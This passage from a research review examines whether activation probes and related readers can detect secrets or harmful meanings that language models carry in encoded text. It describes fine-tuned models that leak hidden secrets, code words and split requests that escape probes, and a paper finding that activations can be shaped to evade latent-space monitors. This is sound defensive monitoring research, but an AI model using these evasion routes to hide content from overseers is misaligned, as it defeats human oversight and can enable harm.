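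High accuracy at the last layer is expected, because the model's next word is nearly determined by then and the choice of word encodes the bit. A defender who knows the scheme could also read most of the bits from the text. The more interesting probes were designed for a defender who suspects a leak but does not know the scheme. They combined the activations from all 32 tokens to estimate a vector representing the secret's four letters. Their score was the cosine similarity between this estimate and the correct vector.

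By this measure, too, the fine-tuned models generally revealed more than the originals. The result held when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instructions, which reduced the damage to the models' general abilities. In one such setup, the similarity was 0.18 for the original Llama and 0.51 for the fine-tuned one. A similarity of 0.51 falls far short of recovering the secret, but it clearly shows that the model carries information about the secret into its answer.

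Westphal and colleagues also ran a control in which they scrambled the 32 bits using a pattern that depended on the secret itself, so a reader would already need to know the secret to unscramble them. Someone with the key could still try all 456,976 four-letter secrets. The table gives the accuracy of the probes for single bits at the last layer.

| Letter code before scrambling | Model | Original | With adapter | All weights trained |
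|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard character code | Llama | 67% | 99% | 97% |
| Standard character code | Ministral | 64% | 99% | 72% |
| Code from the model's vectors | Llama | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| Code from the model's vectors | Ministral | 60% | 66% | 59% |

Only three of the eight fine-tuned models differed clearly from the originals. The probes that estimated the secret's vector did better. With the code from the model's vectors, similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.42 and 0.49 in the two Llama versions, and from 0.25 to 0.51 in Ministral with an adapter. It fell slightly, to 0.22, when the researchers trained all of Ministral's weights.

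Even the defender who did not know the scheme needed the correct secret for each of the 800 training responses. A defender can get these labels by planting secrets, but only after working out what kind of prompt triggers the leak. The defender also needs the original model for comparison and must train new probes for every suspect model. The method therefore suits auditing a model before use, but it would not help against a code that an attacker makes up in a single conversation, because nobody has labeled examples of that code.

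It also does not show that a plaintext probe would work. Zhang and colleagues chose not to retrain their probe on encoded text, because they consider it circular to do that and then credit the model with decoding. In Westphal and colleagues' tests, the hidden content was four random letters, which have no meaning to detect.

### Readers that need no examples of the code

Ideally, a defender would have a reader that works on a new code without any examples of it. One candidate is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. No one seems to have published a test of these features on text in an invented code.

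Methods that put activations into words have hardly been tested on codes either. Fang and colleagues tried several methods on their replaced words, including Patchscopes, but only the logit lens gave usable results. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible method, which trains a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, but it too seems to have no published test on encoded text.

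The closest evidence on such oracles comes from models that have a secret word trained into their weights but never write it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence did not predict whether its answer was right. Listing the possible answers in advance and having the oracle score each one worked better. That would suit a safety filter, which could use a list of dangerous subjects. But these models were not expressing the secret word in any code, so the result is weak evidence about encoded answers.

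One result with the Jacobian lens is suggestive. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the raw sequence of a protein, a string of letters with no English in it, the lens showed words for the protein's biological function. So the lens can sometimes put the meaning of an unreadable string into words. But Claude presumably learned about proteins in training, and it could not have learned an attacker's new code there.

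### Meanings outside the model's reach

Some harmful meanings are beyond any reader of activations, because the model never has them. Suppose two burglars agree by phone that "the roses need water" means that a break-in should go ahead. One of them asks a model to polish a message about roses, and a gardener elsewhere makes exactly the same request. If the prompts and answers are identical, so are the activations, and every probe gives both conversations the same score. In terms of probability,

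P(harmful | text, activations) = P(harmful | text).

A better probe or a larger model would not help, because only the burglars know the missing information. The same is true if an attacker splits a project into harmless questions and asks each in a separate conversation that the model cannot connect to the others.

This kind of secrecy may do limited damage, because a model that doesn't know what a message means cannot contribute dangerous knowledge to it. To get instructions for a poison in coded language, an attacker would normally have to tell the model what the code words mean or give it enough hints to infer them. The meaning would then be in the context, and a probe could in principle detect it.

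The hidden meaning may still be difficult to detect when the answer is fluent text in which ordinary words have a second meaning. A probe may detect that text in a letter cipher looks strange, but a recipe in which "flour" stands for a chemical looks like any other recipe. The activations would have to reflect the agreed meaning more strongly than the familiar one, and the experiment with days of the week suggests that this may not happen for words with strong associations.

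Evidence from ordinary English is mixed on whether probes detect more than individual words. Frank found that in Qwen the same keyword scored differently depending on the sentence around it, so a direction in the activations can respond to more than individual words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested whether harmfulness probes detect anything beyond the words of a prompt. The probes clearly did better than a word-based method on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, and the paper concludes that the probes go beyond the words "only partly".

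A provider has one advantage here because it can read the code's definition wherever the model can. A text classifier that sees the prompt together with the answer, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, may detect that "flour" stands for something else even if a plaintext probe does not. However, the classifier would have to be able to follow the code, and an attacker might spread the definition in small pieces across a long conversation.

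Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that activations can be shaped to look benign to a probe. A determined attacker may therefore be able to hide the harmful meaning even if the model represents it.
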